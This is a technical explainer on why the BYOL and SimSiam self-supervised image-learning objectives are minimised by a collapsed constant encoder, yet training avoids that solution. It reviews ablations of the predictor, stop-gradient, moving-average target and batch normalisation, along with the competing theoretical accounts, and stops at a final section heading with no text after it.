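# Self-supervised objectives whose best solution is collapse, and why training avoids it

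## What are BYOL and SimSiam, and why is collapse their best solution?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. For images, the network is usually an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. A good embedding keeps enough information about the picture for a very simple program to tell whether it shows a dog or a lorry, so engineers can reuse one encoder for many tasks where labels are scarce. BYOL and SimSiam are two methods for training such encoders. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which was developed at DeepMind. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) later introduced SimSiam, which was developed at Facebook AI Research. Both methods minimise a loss (a number that measures error) that reaches its lowest possible value when the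 encoder gives every image the same embedding. Such an encoder is useless, but training usually produces a good one.

### Matching two views

With no labels, the training signal has to come from the images. A common method is to make two randomly altered copies of a photograph, called views. BYOL makes each view by cutting out a random patch, resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels, and shifting its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It sometimes also flips the patch, removes its colour, blurs it or inverts its brightest pixels. If the photograph shows a dog, a person would usually still see the same dog in both views. The network then has to give the two views matching embeddings. The dog's shape helps with this, but tint and framing don't because they differ between the views.

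Matching alone is too easy, because a network with one fixed output for all inputs matches perfectly. Contrastive methods, which led the field in 2020, close this loophole with negative pairs: they pull together the embeddings of two views of one image (a positive pair) and push apart the embeddings of different images. Their usual loss goes by the name InfoNCE. For image *i*, with view embeddings z_i and z_i′, and with z_j for the other images in the batch, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, write it as

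loss_i = −log [ exp(−|z_i − z_i′|²/2) / ( exp(−|z_i − z_i′|²/2) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−|z_i − z_j|²/2) ) ]

The fraction is close to 1 only if the two views of image *i* lie near each other and the other images lie far away. If all embeddings coincide, every distance is zero, so the fraction drops to one over the number of images in the batch and the loss equals that of random guessing.

Contrastive methods need many negatives, including some that are hard to tell from the positive. SimCLR, the standard contrastive method of the time, takes them from the current batch, and Grill and colleagues found that its accuracy fell quickly as they shrank the batch. Other methods keep a memory bank of past embeddings. An encoder can also learn to tell images apart by colour and little else, because two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms while different photographs do not. Distorting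 the colours of the crops makes this harder. When Grill and colleagues left out the distortion, SimCLR lost 22.2 percentage points of accuracy and BYOL lost 9.1.

### One training step of BYOL

The idea for BYOL came from a small experiment. Grill and colleagues took an untrained network with random weights and scored it by linear evaluation, the standard test in this field, which freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its embeddings with labels, and measures the classifier's accuracy on unseen images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the random network scored 1.4%. They then trained a second network to predict the random network's outputs, and this produced a better embedding, which scored 18.8%. BYOL repeats this process continuously, with a target that slowly follows the network in training.

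BYOL therefore uses two networks. The online network, with weights θ, has an encoder, a projector and a predictor. The target network, with weights ξ, has an encoder and projector of the same design but no predictor. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw an image x and make two views of it, v and v′.
2. The online encoder turns v into an embedding y. With a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, y has 2,048 numbers.
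3. The projector, a small two-layer network, reduces y to a projection z of 256 numbers. Earlier work had found that comparing projections gives better embeddings than comparing the embeddings themselves.
4. The target encoder and projector do the same to v′ and give the target projection z′.
5. The predictor, built like the projector, turns z into a guess p at what z′ will be.
6. Divide p and z′ each by its own length, so that only their directions count.
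7. Take the squared distance between the two normalised vectors:

L = ‖ p/‖p‖ − z′/‖z′‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, z′)

This value is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The two views then swap roles, and the full loss is the sum of the two values.

8. Update θ by gradient descent, treating z′ as a constant. This is the stop-gradient: the optimiser may move the prediction towards the target, but it may not move the target towards the prediction.
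9. Move the target weights a little towards the online weights:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

The last line is an exponential moving average (EMA). Grill and colleagues start τ at 0.996, so the target moves 0.4% of the way toward the online network at each step and reflects roughly the last 250 steps. They raise τ to 1 by the end of training, when the target stops changing. After training, they keep only the online encoder.

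Weight decay and batch normalisation, two ordinary parts of the recipe, matter for collapse. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. A batch normalisation layer subtracts from each coordinate of its input that coordinate's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, even though BYOL's loss never compares different images.

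### SimSiam: the same without a moving average

Chen and He describe SimSiam as "BYOL without the momentum encoder", the momentum encoder being the moving-average target. One network f, which here includes the projector, processes both views x₁ and x₂. A predictor h then acts on one side. With p₁ = h(f(x₁)) and z₂ = f(x₂), the error is the negative cosine

D(p₁, z₂) = −cos(p₁, z₂)

and the loss for an image averages the two directions, with a stop-gradient on each target:

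L = ½ D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

In the first term, the optimiser treats the target z₂ as a constant. In the second, the view x₂ produces the prediction p₂, and the gradient flows through p₂. The network therefore learns from both views, but no gradient flows through the targets.

SimSiam's loss D is equivalent to BYOL's. BYOL's squared error is 2 − 2 cos, and D equals half of that, minus 1, so whatever lowers one lowers the other. The methods differ in the target, which SimSiam computes with the current network and BYOL with a slow average of the network's past weights. SimSiam also runs on modest hardware. Chen and He used batches of 512 images and plain stochastic gradient descent, while BYOL's main runs used batches of 4,096 spread over 512 of Google's TPU cores. After 100 passes through ImageNet, SimSiam scored 67.7% in linear evaluation.

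### A constant embedding attains the minimum

No cosine exceeds 1. BYOL's squared error therefore cannot fall below 0, nor SimSiam's loss below −1, whatever the weights.

If the last layers of the projector and the predictor both have zero weights and the same nonzero offset vector c, they output c for every view of every image. In BYOL, the target network must also have the same weights as the online network. The prediction then equals the target, so their cosine is 1 for every pair of views, and the loss is 0 for BYOL and −1 for SimSiam. A constant embedding is therefore a global minimum of both losses. Batch normalisation at the end of SimSiam's projector does not rule this out, since a learned scale of zero and an offset of c give the same output.

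Training that began at this point would also stay collapsed, because the gradient is zero at the loss's minimum and averaging two identical sets of weights changes nothing. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that BYOL's updates have such undesirable equilibria, but report that none of their runs converged to one.

In theory, an encoder that gave each photograph its own embedding, identical for all possible views, would reach the same minimum loss as a constant encoder. Random cropping makes such an encoder unattainable in practice, because one crop may show a dog's head and the next mostly grass, and no predictor can work out from the first what the second will contain. An encoder that records what it is shown therefore has a higher loss than a constant one.

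For a concrete comparison, suppose an informative encoder maps images of a dog, a car and a tree to three well-separated directions in two dimensions. The embeddings of each image's two views differ by 10, 20 and 5 degrees, respectively. For simplicity, the predictor leaves its input unchanged, and the errors are for one direction of prediction.

| Image | View 1 | View 2 | Squared error (BYOL) | Negative cosine (SimSiam) |
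|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.030 | −0.985 |
| Car | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.77, 0.64) | 0.121 | −0.940 |
| Tree | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.42, −0.91) | 0.008 | −0.996 |
| Average, informative encoder | | | 0.053 | −0.974 |
| Every image, constant encoder | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 | −1 |

The constant encoder has the lowest loss under both methods, even though its output can't distinguish a dog from a car. With an encoder that does distinguish images, a trained predictor would narrow the gap in loss by predicting the average target, but some error would remain because the views are drawn at random each time.

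InfoNCE reverses the order of the two encoders. On the same embeddings, the formula above gives an average loss of 0.38 for the informative encoder and log 3, or 1.10, for the constant one. The reversal comes entirely from the negative pairs, which BYOL and SimSiam don't use.

A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the encoder is good. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang et al., 2025), which studies video models trained like BYOL, calls their loss a poor proxy for the quality of their embeddings, because collapsed solutions can also have near-zero loss.

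### Complete and dimensional collapse

The constant encoder is an example of complete collapse, in which every input gets the same embedding. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ from image to image but occupy only some of the available dimensions. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) links complete collapse to vanishing variance, and dimensional collapse to strong correlation between the embedding's coordinates, so that several of them carry the same information.

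The singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix distinguish the cases. They measure how far the embeddings spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For the first view of each image, the informative encoder in the table has singular values of 0.5 and 0.5, so its embeddings spread evenly over both dimensions. If a different encoder gave the dog and the tree (1, 0) and the car (−1, 0), the singular values would be 0.89 and 0. The embeddings would vary along only one dimension, which would separate the car from the other two but not the dog from the tree. Under complete collapse, both values are 0. If the two views of each image had identical embeddings, BYOL's loss would be 0 for the half-collapsed encoder too.

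Dimensional collapse also occurs in methods that use negative pairs. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with 128-dimensional embeddings and found that some of the singular values had dropped to zero. Pushing different images apart stops their embeddings from all landing on one point, but it does not force the embeddings to span all the available dimensions.

### The result of 2020

BYOL's score was surprising for a method whose objective is best solved by collapse. With a ResNet-50, it reached 74.3% on ImageNet in linear evaluation, where a completely collapsed encoder would score 0.1%, the same as chance. In Grill and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier self-supervised method, which used negative pairs, scored 73.0%, and SimCLR scored 69.3%. ResNet-50s trained from scratch with labels scored 76.5% in one study and 78.9% in another. A larger BYOL network reached 79.6%.

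Those numbers are out of date, but the training scheme is still in use. Meta's *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) trains video encoders of up to two billion parameters with a stop-gradient and a moving-average target, and notes that a constant encoder would be a trivial solution to the task. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025), an image model with 6.7 billion parameters, also uses a moving-average target and adds a loss term that spreads the embeddings apart. The radar-image model *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) uses a moving-average target too.

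A network can minimise the BYOL and SimSiam losses by giving every input the same output, but gradient descent normally ends at a higher loss with a far more useful encoder. Neither loss has a term that penalises the constant solution, so something else in the procedure must keep training away from it: the predictor, the stop-gradient, BYOL's moving-average target, weight decay, batch normalisation, the starting weights, or several of these together. Grill and colleagues guessed that the combination of the predictor and the moving average prevents collapse in BYOL, but SimSiam avoids collapse without a moving average.

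## Which parts of the method prevent collapse?

The BYOL and SimSiam teams each removed one part of their method at a time and retrained to find out what prevents collapse. Their results, all from 2020, showed that neither method works without its predictor, but seemed at first to conflict on the moving average. Researchers also disagreed about batch normalisation throughout the second half of that year.

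### Removing parts from BYOL

Grill and colleagues trained each variant for 300 epochs (passes through ImageNet) with three random seeds and scored it by linear evaluation. The target never changes when the decay rate τ is 1, and it is copied from the online network at every step when τ is 0.

| BYOL variant, 300 epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method, τ starting at 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Slower target, τ starting at 0.999 | 69.8% |
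| Faster target, τ starting at 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Fixed random target, τ = 1 | 18.8% |
| No moving average, τ = 0 | 0.3% |
| No predictor | 0.2% |
| No predictor and no target network | 0.1% (chance) |

The online network that scores 18.8% has not completely collapsed. Its target, a frozen random network, gives different outputs for different images, and a constant output would predict them badly. The online network's accuracy is low because the target is poor (the random network itself scores 1.4%) and never improves.

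A good fixed target can work well. Li and colleagues trained a video encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels, froze it, and used its embeddings as targets for a second encoder. With the same videos and the same total number of training steps, the second encoder beat V-JEPA 2, which uses a moving-average target, by 2.3% on average over six benchmarks. BYOL can collapse because its target is updated from the same network that is trained to match it.

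Grill and colleagues also tested BYOL with negative pairs added to the loss, and there removing the predictor or the target network made little difference. The version with both scored 70.9%, compared with 70.7% without the predictor and 69.1% without the target network. So the network can learn without these parts, and BYOL needs them because its own loss doesn't penalise collapse.

### Removing parts from SimSiam

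Chen and He ran their removals for 100 epochs, so their numbers are not directly comparable with BYOL's.

| SimSiam variant, 100 epochs | Accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.7% | No collapse |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Collapse |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Collapse |
| Predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% | Loss stayed high, no collapse |

The stop-gradient test is the cleanest of these, because Chen and He changed nothing else. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1, its lowest possible value, and the standard deviation of each coordinate of the normalised output across images was zero. With it, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d, or about 0.022 for SimSiam's 2,048 dimensions, as expected for vectors scattered evenly over a sphere. These measurements are needed to identify collapse because a network whose loss diverges can also have chance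 accuracy, 0.1%.

With a frozen predictor, training never converged because the predictor could not adapt to the embeddings. This failure shows that the predictor has to learn, but not that a learning predictor prevents collapse.

Removing the predictor is a less independent test than it looks. Without it, SimSiam's loss becomes

½ D(z₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(z₂, stopgrad(z₁))

The first half of the loss moves z₁ towards z₂, and the second moves z₂ towards z₁. Together they give exactly half the gradient of D(z₁, z₂) without a stop-gradient. Removing the predictor therefore also cancels the effect of the stop-gradient. However, Chen and He found that a one-directional loss, which avoids this cancellation, also fails without a predictor.

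The positions of the predictor and the stop-gradient also matter. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed collapse when they put a predictor on both branches, and also when they blocked the gradient on the predictor's side instead of the target's.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) supports the stop-gradient result in another setting, a small network that learns embeddings for both the images and the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without a stop-gradient, the separation between the label embeddings decayed towards zero late in training, but with one it levelled off and training accuracy stayed high.

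### Why BYOL failed without a moving average and SimSiam did not

SimSiam also has no moving average, yet it scored 67.7%, while BYOL without its moving average scored 0.3%. Grill and colleagues labelled their BYOL runs inconsistently, which explains part of the contradiction. Their main results list 0.3% for a run that keeps the stop-gradient and drops only the moving average. Their appendix lists 0.3% for a run in which the gradient also flows into the target, and 5.5% for the run that keeps the stop-gradient. If the appendix is right, the 0.3% comes from removing both the moving average and the stop-gradient.

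An accuracy of 5.5% is still a failure, but raising the predictor's learning rate fixes it. Grill and colleagues kept the stop-gradient, left out the moving average, and reached 62.8% with the predictor alone at twice the normal rate and 66.6% at ten times. When they raised the projector's rate tenfold as well, accuracy fell to 8.3% and varied widely between seeds. Avoiding collapse apparently depends on how fast the predictor learns compared with the network that feeds it. These runs appeared in a later version of the BYOL paper, at about the time Chen and He were finishing SimSiam.

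This suggests that the moving average helps by changing the target slowly enough for even a slow predictor to keep up. If the target changes at every step, the predictor has to learn faster. According to *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024), SimSiam depends on a predictor with a high learning rate, while BYOL gives its predictor a lower one and compensates with the moving average.

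The account fits BYOL's learning-rate runs well. It is harder to confirm from SimSiam's success, because SimSiam also differs from BYOL in its optimiser, its batch size and the shape of its projector and predictor. Either way, a moving average isn't required to prevent collapse, though it can improve accuracy. In Chen and He's comparison, BYOL was less accurate than SimSiam after 100 epochs (66.5% against 68.1%) but more accurate after 800 (74.3% against 71.3%).

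### The dispute over batch normalisation

In the Imbue blog post *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (August 2020), Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed another explanation of why BYOL avoids collapse. Their own version of BYOL had done no better than a random baseline because they had left batch normalisation out of the projector and predictor.

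They then tested this deliberately by training a small network (ResNet-18) for ten epochs on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With batch normalisation in both the projector and the predictor, accuracy was 57.7%. Without it in either, accuracy was 28.3%, against 28.8% for the random baseline. A single batch normalisation layer raised accuracy to 55.3% when placed in the projector and 48% when placed in the predictor. Layer normalisation, which rescales each image's activations without using other images, gave only 29.4%.

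The failed runs had collapsed. Without batch normalisation, the average cosine similarity between the projections of two different images was 0.9999, the same as for two views of one image. With batch normalisation, it was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for two views of one image.

Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that BYOL was implicitly doing contrastive learning. Subtracting the batch average compares each image with the average image, so the other images in the batch act as negatives. On this view, those negatives explained how BYOL avoided collapse. This was a reasonable reading of the data, and the layer-normalisation result in particular seemed to support it.

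Imbue's own follow-up runs cast doubt on this explanation. The *Appendix* to its post reports that networks with batch normalisation only in the encoder collapsed at first but later recovered, with the loss rising and the embeddings improving. These networks did not seem to collapse at all when trained with LARS, BYOL's optimiser, which sets a separate learning rate for each layer.

Some networks without any batch normalisation recovered from collapse. One recovered under LARS at a learning rate of 0.2 but stayed collapsed at 0.1. Another, trained with plain gradient descent and a small weight decay, left the collapsed state around epoch 100 and ended at 56%. Fetterman and Albrecht regarded these settings as fragile substitutes for batch normalisation. But if a network can escape collapse without comparing images, hidden negatives can't be the whole explanation.

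In October 2020, Richemond, Grill and colleagues, most of whom had co-written the BYOL paper, replied with *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. They confirmed that BYOL in its usual form scores 0.1% on ImageNet when all batch normalisation is removed. With batch normalisation in the encoder alone, it scored 72.1% after 300 epochs, close to the full version's 73.2%. They suggest that Fetterman and Albrecht saw collapse with the encoder-only version because of their optimiser.

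In the same set of runs, SimCLR also scored 0.1% without any normalisation, even though it has explicit negative pairs. A network can evidently fail without normalisation for reasons unrelated to missing negatives. Richemond and colleagues proposed that bad starting weights are the cause. Deep networks with badly scaled weights are hard to train, and the problem is worse for BYOL because a badly scaled network also produces its targets.

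"BYOL works even without batch statistics" tested whether BYOL needs a hidden comparison between images to avoid collapse. It passed one batch of images through a network with batch normalisation and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ at each normalisation layer. It then removed the normalisation but kept the trainable scale and offset, usually starting them at 1/σ and −μ/σ. The network therefore began training as if normalised, but from then on no image affected the output for another. It scored 65.7% after 1,000 epochs, so BYOL does not need such a comparison to avoid collapse.

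That result was still 8.6 points below the full method's 74.3%, and the difference might have come from hidden negatives. Richemond and colleagues therefore replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of activations within one image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the weights. Neither uses other images in the batch. This version scored 73.9%. They had also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and target decay rate, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it still shows that BYOL can do nearly as well with no information about other images in the batch. Batch normalisation may still have a contrastive effect where it is present.

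Chen and He removed batch normalisation from SimSiam's projector and predictor, and accuracy fell to 34.6% without collapse. This result alone would not refute Fetterman and Albrecht, because the main encoder kept its batch normalisation. The run without a stop-gradient is stronger evidence against them, because it collapsed even with all of SimSiam's usual batch normalisation, including a layer on the projector's output. Fetterman and Albrecht had written that batch normalisation makes such a collapse impossible.

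Even where batch normalisation keeps embeddings from becoming constant, it still allows dimensional collapse, according to *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. The paper reports that a stronger version, which also removes correlations between coordinates, prevents this.

### Necessary parts and useful ones

In SimSiam, the stop-gradient and a trained predictor are both necessary. The same appears to be true of BYOL, whose moving-average target includes a stop-gradient. These requirements apply only to the standard designs, since Chen and He got 55.0% accuracy without a predictor in a modified method that stores a running average of each image's embeddings.

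The other parts, including the moving average and batch normalisation, mostly affect accuracy, although the remaining settings need more care without these two. A large batch also mostly affects accuracy, and SimSiam lost only 2.0 points when Chen and He cut the batch to 64 images. SimSiam also avoided collapse with a one-directional loss and with a different measure of similarity. The role of weight decay is less clear. Grill and colleagues report that BYOL diverges without it, which is a different failure from collapse, while in Fetterman and Albrecht's runs it sometimes reversed collapse.

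Knowing that a part is necessary doesn't explain how it works. BYOL's 5.5% run failed even though it had a stop-gradient and a trained predictor, so those two parts are not sufficient. Whether the moving average looked necessary depended on the predictor's learning rate. A removal experiment measures what a part contributes given the other choices in the setup, and changing those choices can reverse the conclusion.

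The parts may also all adjust the same ratio. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analyse early training near the collapsed state in related models. They find that the predictor's scale, the share of the input masked, and the moving average all change the ratio of a force that makes directions in the embedding grow to one that makes them shrink. On that account, collapse depends on this ratio, and no single component prevents it.

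Even with every part of the method in place, a constant encoder has the lowest loss. Removing parts shows under which conditions training avoids that solution, but not how it does so. Chen and He acknowledged this about SimSiam, writing that its avoidance of collapse "still remains as an empirical observation".

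## Is the stop-gradient solving a different optimisation problem?

A stop-gradient removes part of the gradient, so SimSiam and BYOL do not follow the full gradient of their losses. Training may instead solve a different problem, for which a constant embedding is a poor solution. In 2020, Chen and He proposed an interpretation of this kind for SimSiam, treating the targets as a second set of unknowns. Grill and colleagues proposed one for BYOL the same year, assuming a predictor that is always close to optimal. Neither interpretation explains on its own why training avoids collapse, though the second comes closer.

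### A table of targets

Chen and He start from a loss with an extra vector η_x for every image x in the training set:

L(θ, η) = E ‖ F_θ(T(x)) − η_x ‖²

F_θ is the encoder with weights θ, T is a random alteration that turns image x into a view, and E is the average over images and alterations. The vector η_x is the embedding assigned to x. These vectors form a table with one row per image, and the optimiser can set each row freely, so η_x need not come from a network.

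Minimising L over the weights and the table together is hard, but each half is manageable while the other stands still:

1. Keep the table and train the network to match it: θᵗ ← argmin_θ L(θ, ηᵗ⁻¹)
2. Keep the network and recompute the table: ηᵗ ← argmin_η L(θᵗ, η)

The clustering algorithm k-means works the same way. It assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. In Chen and He's comparison, θ corresponds to the centres and η_x to the assignment of point x.

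Step 2 has an exact solution. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so η_x becomes the mean embedding of all possible views of x. Computing that is impractical, and Chen and He take two shortcuts. They first replace the mean with the embedding of one random view, T′(x), which turns step 1 into

θᵗ⁺¹ ← argmin_θ E ‖ F_θ(T(x)) − F_θᵗ(T′(x)) ‖²

The target uses the old weights θᵗ, which are constants in this step, so no gradient flows through it. Taking a single gradient step instead of solving the minimisation then gives SimSiam with its stop-gradient but without its predictor.

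Chen and He suggest that the predictor makes up for the first shortcut, which uses a single random view in place of an average over views. A predictor that minimises squared error outputs the expected embedding of the other view, so it could learn that average over many epochs.

### Old targets work, and so does a running average

If SimSiam alternates between two optimisation problems, it should still work when it takes many steps on one before returning to the other. Chen and He tested this by computing and storing the targets for many steps in advance, then training against them. Ordinary SimSiam, which computes new targets at every step, scored 68.1% on ImageNet. Targets stored for 10 steps gave 68.7%, for 100 steps 68.9%, and for a whole epoch 67.0%. The network can evidently learn from targets that are thousands of steps out of date. These runs kept SimSiam's predictor, so they don't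 show that alternation works without one.

The running-average method, which reached 55.0% without a predictor, tests that more directly. Each update combined 80% of an image's old average with 20% of its newest embedding.

"Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning" also reports tests on other methods. Adding a predictor to SimCLR changed its accuracy from 66.5% to 66.4%, and adding a stop-gradient as well lowered it to 66.0%. SwAV, which already alternates between clustering images and training the network, diverged when its stop-gradient was removed. Both results fit the idea that a stop-gradient is useful in alternating methods but not in general.

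Constants also minimise L(θ, η), since L is zero if the encoder outputs c for every view and every η_x equals c. Solving both steps exactly can lead to such a solution. Suppose a photograph of a dog and one of a car each yield a distinctive crop three times in four, and otherwise the same crop of plain grass. Let the embeddings start at (1, 1) for the dog crop, (1, −1) for the car crop and (1, 0) for the grass. Step 2 sets the table to the averages, (1, 0.75) for the dog photograph and (1, −0.75) for the car photograph. Step 1 then moves the two distinctive crops to those values and leaves the grass at (1, 0), halfway between them. Every round multiplies the second coordinate, the only one that separates dog from car, by 0.75. After ten rounds it is 0.06, and L is close to zero. Rescaling the vectors to equal length doesn't help, because both directions still converge on (1, 0).

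Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis addresses only what the optimisation problem might be, not why training avoids collapse. They tentatively suggest that a constant table may be hard for training to reach from its starting point. A randomly initialised network is unlikely to give every image the same output, so the table starts out varied, and the algorithm never computes gradients for all the rows jointly.

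### Objections to the predictor as an average

Zhang and colleagues accept the numbers but dispute what the running average shows about the predictor. In the 55.0% run, the average is on the target side, where no gradient flows, whereas SimSiam's predictor is on the other side. The closest analogue would be a predictor on the target side, and that arrangement collapsed in the experiments described earlier.

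They then tested explicit averaging on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. If the predictor helps by approximating the mean over views, computing that mean directly should help at least as much. They made 10 views of each image, embedded them all with the current network, and trained the first embedding to match the mean of the other nine, with a stop-gradient on the mean. The network collapsed completely, with 1% accuracy (chance) and no variation between outputs, and it also collapsed with 25 views. In the same setting, Chen and He's running average reached 46.57% without a predictor, and full SimSiam reached 66.62%.

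With squared error, the updates average out to gradient descent on the spread of an image's embeddings around their mean, because any of the ten views may be the first. The stop-gradient changes only the size of the step. This explains the collapse, since a constant encoder has no spread.

The running average must therefore help in some way other than by averaging over views. The obvious candidate is the age of its embeddings, which come from about the last five epochs and were computed with older weights. Old targets are not always enough to prevent collapse, because BYOL without a predictor also had them and scored 0.2%. However, its targets lagged by much less, starting at about 100 steps, or a third of an epoch.

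Zhang and colleagues' last objection is weaker. They trained another network to recover the embedding from the predictor's output, and used the result as the target. Accuracy was only slightly below SimSiam's. They argue that if the predictor's output were the mean over all views, no network could recover the embedding of one particular view from it. That rules out the strict version of Chen and He's claim. But the best predictor outputs the expected target given the embedding it receives, and this equals the image's mean only if that embedding identifies the image. If it does not, the prediction can differ between views of the same image, and an inverse may exist.

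### What a perfect predictor would do

Grill and colleagues base their reading of BYOL on that same best predictor. Write z for the online projection and z′ for the target projection. For simplicity they drop the normalisation and consider one direction of prediction. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error is then the conditional mean:

q*(z) = E[z′ | z]

Its remaining error is whatever z cannot tell it about z′, which is the conditional variance summed over the coordinates i of the target:

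E ‖ q*(z) − z′ ‖² = E Σ_i Var(z′_i | z)

Changing the encoder's weights changes both the predictor's input and which predictor is best. The second change contributes nothing to the gradient of this error, because small changes to the best predictor have no first-order effect on the error (the envelope theorem). BYOL's gradient includes only the first change and holds the target constant. So if the predictor is perfect, each encoder update is a gradient descent step on the target's conditional variance.

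Throwing information away cannot reduce that variance. For any random quantities X, Y and Z, knowing Y and Z together leaves on average no more uncertainty about X than knowing Y alone:

E Var(X | Y, Z) ≤ E Var(X | Y)

Suppose the target has one coordinate, +1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and the two are equally common. If z separates dogs from cars, the predictor can reach an error of 0. If z is constant, the predictor's best guess is 0 and the error is 1. Making the encoder constant therefore does not reduce the error when the target varies.

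The stop-gradient is essential to this argument. If the optimiser could also change the target weights to reduce the conditional variance, it could eliminate the error by making z′ constant. BYOL instead moves the target towards the online network, which transfers any new information from the online network to the target. On this reading, the slow moving average matters because it keeps the predictor near its optimum.

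Grill and colleagues hypothesise from this that the collapsed states are unstable, but the argument doesn't prove it. In the dog-and-car example, a target that is already constant gives an error of 0 for every encoder, so starting to separate the two doesn't lower the error. The inequality also concerns the information in the embeddings, not their size. A perfect predictor can undo any shrinking of z, so the loss stays the same however small the embeddings become.

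### Conserved embeddings in a linear model

The argument can be made exact for linear networks. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied a method that predicts the embedding of an environment's next state from that of its current state. The encoder is a matrix Φ that turns a state x into an embedding z = Φᵀx, and the predictor is a matrix P. They prove that ΦᵀΦ never changes during training if P is the exact least-squares solution at every moment, the target has a stop-gradient, and the learning rate is vanishingly small.

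Let e be the prediction error. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs z, so E[z eᵀ] = 0. The encoder's update is proportional to −E[x eᵀ]Pᵀ. Multiplying it by Φᵀ gives −E[z eᵀ]Pᵀ, which is zero, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant.

The columns of Φ are the coordinates of the embedding, and ΦᵀΦ determines their lengths and the angles between them. Training can rotate the columns together, but it can't shrink them or make two different columns equal. An embedding that starts out varied therefore cannot collapse, even though Φ = 0 would minimise the loss.

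Tang and colleagues checked this in 100 randomly generated environments, using two-column embeddings whose columns started at right angles. The columns began to line up when the gradient flowed into the target or when noise made the predictor suboptimal.

Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, reach a related picture for BYOL with a linear predictor. For a batch with online projections Z and target projections Z′, the least-squares predictor is

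P* = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀZ′

and its predictions are the orthogonal projection of Z′ onto the space that the columns of Z span. The loss is the part of Z′ that lies outside this space. The encoder can reduce it by making Z cover more of what the target contains. Without a stop-gradient, the network could instead reduce it by collapsing the targets.

### Trying a near-perfect predictor

Grill and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing the moving average and improving the predictor. In one version, they solved for the best linear predictor on each batch, using the formula above, and passed the gradient through it to the encoder. This scored 52.5% on ImageNet after 300 epochs, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary predictor in the same setup. The usual predictor scored higher, at 66.6%, when trained at ten times its normal learning rate, and twenty times the normal rate brought no further gain.

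These results support the claim that a good predictor can replace the moving average. They don't show that a better predictor always gives a better encoder, because the exact solution did worse than the fast predictor. The exact solution's linearity doesn't seem to be the reason. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) reports 68.1% on ImageNet for a trained linear predictor without a moving average, although its setup differed from BYOL's.

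Tian and colleagues also tried the optimal linear predictor directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 for 100 epochs and repeated each setting five times.

| Linear predictor | With moving average | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by gradient descent | 74.5% | 72.9% |
| Trained, but forced to be symmetric | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| Solved for at every batch | 40.7% | 39.5% |
| Solved for at every fifth batch | 35.6% | 32.2% |

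Using a predictor that is optimal by construction lowered the score by more than 30 points, with or without a moving average. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that BYOL needs a near-optimal predictor.

Tian and colleagues, however, added regularisation and made the correlation between online and target embeddings symmetric before solving for the "optimal" predictor, so it was not quite the one in Grill and colleagues' argument. The symmetry might explain why this predictor failed without a moving average, since a trained symmetric predictor also did badly there. But the trained symmetric predictor scored 75.1% with a moving average, so symmetry can't easily explain the failure in that case. The accuracies alone also don't show collapse, since an untrained network scored 28.8% on the same images in Fetterman and Albrecht's experiments.

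Tian and colleagues argue that the encoder has to grow along with the predictor. In their linear model, the faster the predictor learns relative to the encoder, the less the embedding grows, and an infinitely fast predictor leaves it at its starting size. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' theorem, in which a perfect predictor keeps the embedding from growing or shrinking. The explanation is incomplete, because an embedding of fixed size can still improve by rotating towards more useful features. The linear model excludes this possibility because it assumes the data vary equally in every direction.

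Numerical error may also contribute. Early in training, the embeddings may vary very little in some directions, and inverting ZᵀZ then magnifies small errors. Richemond and colleagues offer this as one reason the exact formula can perform poorly.

A predictor therefore has to learn quickly, but solving for the optimal predictor exactly can do more harm than good. The conditional-variance argument doesn't show how quickly the predictor must learn, because it covers one encoder update against a fixed target. BYOL moves the target after every update, and Grill and colleagues suspect that no single loss decreases as the encoder and target change together.

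## Do the updates follow any loss function at all?

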